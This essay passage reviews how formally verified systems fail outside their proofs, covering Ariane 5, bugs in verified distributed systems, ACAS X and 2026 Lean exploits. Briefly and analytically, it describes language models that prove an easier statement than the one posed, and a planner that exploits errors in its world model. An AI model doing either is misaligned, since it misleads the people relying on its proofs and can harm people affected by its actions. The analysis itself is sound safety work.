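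Garlington, who developed flight-control software for fighter aircraft, replied in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) that a long series of things would have had to go right. Garlington pointed out that the team considered an overflow improbable and so might never have written the condition. They could also have written it incorrectly, as the published example shows. The example takes an integer as input, but the real error occurred while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer, before the condition would have applied. The example also has no lower limit, although a value below −32,768 would cause the same error.

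Even if the condition had been correct, reviewers at the supplier would have lacked the trajectory needed to evaluate it, and tests without that trajectory would not have violated it. But an integrated test with the real units and trajectory would have exposed the fault without any contract. Jézéquel answered that the article had been "much less ambitious" than Garlington supposed.

Garlington's objections are strong against a condition that people have to write and review, but weaker against one that a verifier requires them to prove. A verifier can derive from the conversion itself that the value must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. It then rejects the program until someone proves that horizontal bias stays in this range. Such a proof needs a limit on horizontal velocity, so the missing trajectory would have blocked the proof instead of going unnoticed.

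The engineers could still have entered Ariane 4's limit as an assumption, and the proof would have passed. But the theorem would then have included the limit as a condition that a program could compare with Ariane 5's trajectory, provided someone supplied the trajectory.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

The Ariane engineers relied on informal reasoning. For software with machine-checked proofs, the most detailed evidence comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. In each system, the developers had proved that the protocol for keeping the copies consistent was correct. The researchers spent more than eight months searching and found 16 bugs:

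| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer between the proved code and the network or disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings. Verdi's developers assumed that a server receives each client request in one piece, but a network can deliver it in several, and the server crashed when that happened. Verdi also erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely stored the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. The proof did not cover memory use, and code that a tool had generated from the verified program ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

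The bugs in the other two categories could make a proof worthless. When IronFleet's prover crashed, the build tool reported that verification had succeeded, even for programs that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues also changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out a duplicated request twice. The altered program still passed verification, because the specification didn't require that protection. The developers already knew about this gap and didn't consider it a bug.

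Chapar shows that stating an assumption formally does not ensure that the real code meets it. Its algorithm needs reliable delivery, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could therefore overwrite newer data with older data. The developers replied that the guarantee holds if the communication properties in their formal model hold.

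Testing was better at finding such mismatches. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and runs the verifier on programs it should reject. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Such testing is feasible because the code connecting verified parts to everything else is typically only a few hundred lines long.

The proofs were still valuable. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, while users and developers of four widely used systems without proofs reported 12 in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues do not compare the totals directly, because the unverified systems are larger, have far more users and were searched for bugs in a different way. But they give a plausible reason why the verified systems had none, which is that a bug can survive in proved code only if the specification or the verifier has a matching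 fault that hides it.

### A region for collision-avoidance advice

ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system, is a more encouraging example. It advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, using a very large table that a computer optimised in advance. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) derives explicit conditions under which each piece of advice is safe.

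They define a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Their model assumes that sensors are perfect, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed. It also assumes that, for most advice, the pilot begins to comply within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity.

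Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the other aircraft is in level flight. The advice is safe if, at every future time t,

|r − vt| > 500 or h < hₜ − 100.

Here r is the current horizontal distance in feet, v is the closing speed, h is the other aircraft's current height above the pilot, and hₜ is the least height the pilot can have gained by time t while complying. If both aircraft start in level flight at the same altitude, close at 500 feet per second and the pilot reacts at once, the pilot needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The aircraft must still be more than 500 feet apart at that point, so the advice is safe if they start more than about 3,280 feet apart.

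Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that advice inside these regions never leads to a near collision in the model. They also proved that a second formula, which doesn't contain t, describes the same regions. A program can evaluate that formula with simple arithmetic.

The theorem alone did not show that ACAS X was safe. The model discards every run in which the system gives advice outside its safe region, so the theorem would be true even if the real table contained only bad advice. The researchers compared the regions with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. With pilots assumed to take three seconds to react, the table's advice failed the safety condition at 2.3 per cent of the points, about 15 billion, even though better advice was available. The other 97.7 per cent include points where no advice could meet the condition.

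In one of these cases, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. Without advice, they would pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart. But the table's advice is not to climb, so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other aircraft passes within 70 feet vertically. The developers traced the problem mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table and began to improve them.

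Many of the 15 billion points may be harmless, because the model assumes that the pilot follows the same advice forever, while ACAS X can revise it every second. The comparison may also have missed dangerous points, because the model leaves out aircraft that turn. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. They compared the table with the regions but did not test that assumption against real traffic.

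### Failures in 2026

AI systems now write verified software, and failures outside their proofs have begun to appear. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a data-compression program, and proved in Lean that decompression exactly restores every input smaller than one gigabyte. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another AI agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on inputs designed to break it. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

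One bug was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, but on a 64-bit computer the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 2⁶⁴. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore reserves only 23, and the program can write far beyond them. The calculation is correct for every n up to 2⁶⁴ − 25, a validity region that can be stated in one line and that a program could easily have enforced.

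Later that year, the security company Trail of Bits found a fault in how Lean extracts part of a text. For an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, while the compiled code returns the whole text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) combines the two results into a contradiction, from which anything follows, including the theorem. But Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and this proof's list included an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler. A person or program checking the list could have rejected the proof.

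That safeguard does not catch everything. According to a security advisory on Openwall (2026), someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, in July 2026. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Both the kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it, and the list of axioms contained nothing suspicious. A user identified the exploit three days later. A certificate therefore also depends on its checker, although both of these false proofs were mathematical and neither involved a system in operation.

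AI can also prove the wrong statement. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model sometimes proves an easier version of a problem without showing that it is equivalent to the original. A validity statement written this way could describe a simpler plant than the real one.

### From software and aircraft to open environments

These cases support the view that assumptions fail more often than proofs do. Of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems, 13 were in the connecting layer or the specification and three were in the tools. But the figures can't show how often verified systems fail, because the study covered only three prototypes and excluded bugs in operating systems, hardware and the verifiers' core. Reports of failures also leave out the verified systems that worked.

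In most of these cases, someone already knew the fact that made the assumption false. Engineers knew Ariane 5's trajectory, and programmers knew that UDP can duplicate messages. A checkable statement is useful in such cases because a program can compare it with the known facts. There is much less reason to expect it to help in cases like the vessel's contaminated batch, where nobody knew the relevant fact.

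Software is also unusually easy to test. A computer can duplicate a network message thousands of times without hurting anyone, and the code connecting a verified program to its surroundings is often short enough to examine line by line. An AI system that manages a chemical plant or advises millions of people affects its surroundings in many more ways, and each realistic trial may take days or put someone at risk.

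ACAS X is closer to an open environment because it depends on what pilots do. The researchers set limits on each pilot's reaction rather than predicting it, such as the longest delay and the strongest acceleration in the wrong direction, and proved safety for every reaction within those limits. This works well for aircraft because the laws of motion are known and engines and wings restrict what a pilot can do. For an economy or an ecosystem, limits wide enough to be correct may be too wide to be useful.

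Powerful AI could make the problem worse than the software record suggests. Ordinary archive files don't have declared sizes in the exabytes, so lean-zip might have run for years without that crash. The agent found it within a day because it was searching for inputs the programmers had not considered. A planner that exploits its world model's errors could reach similarly unlikely conditions without anyone intending it to.
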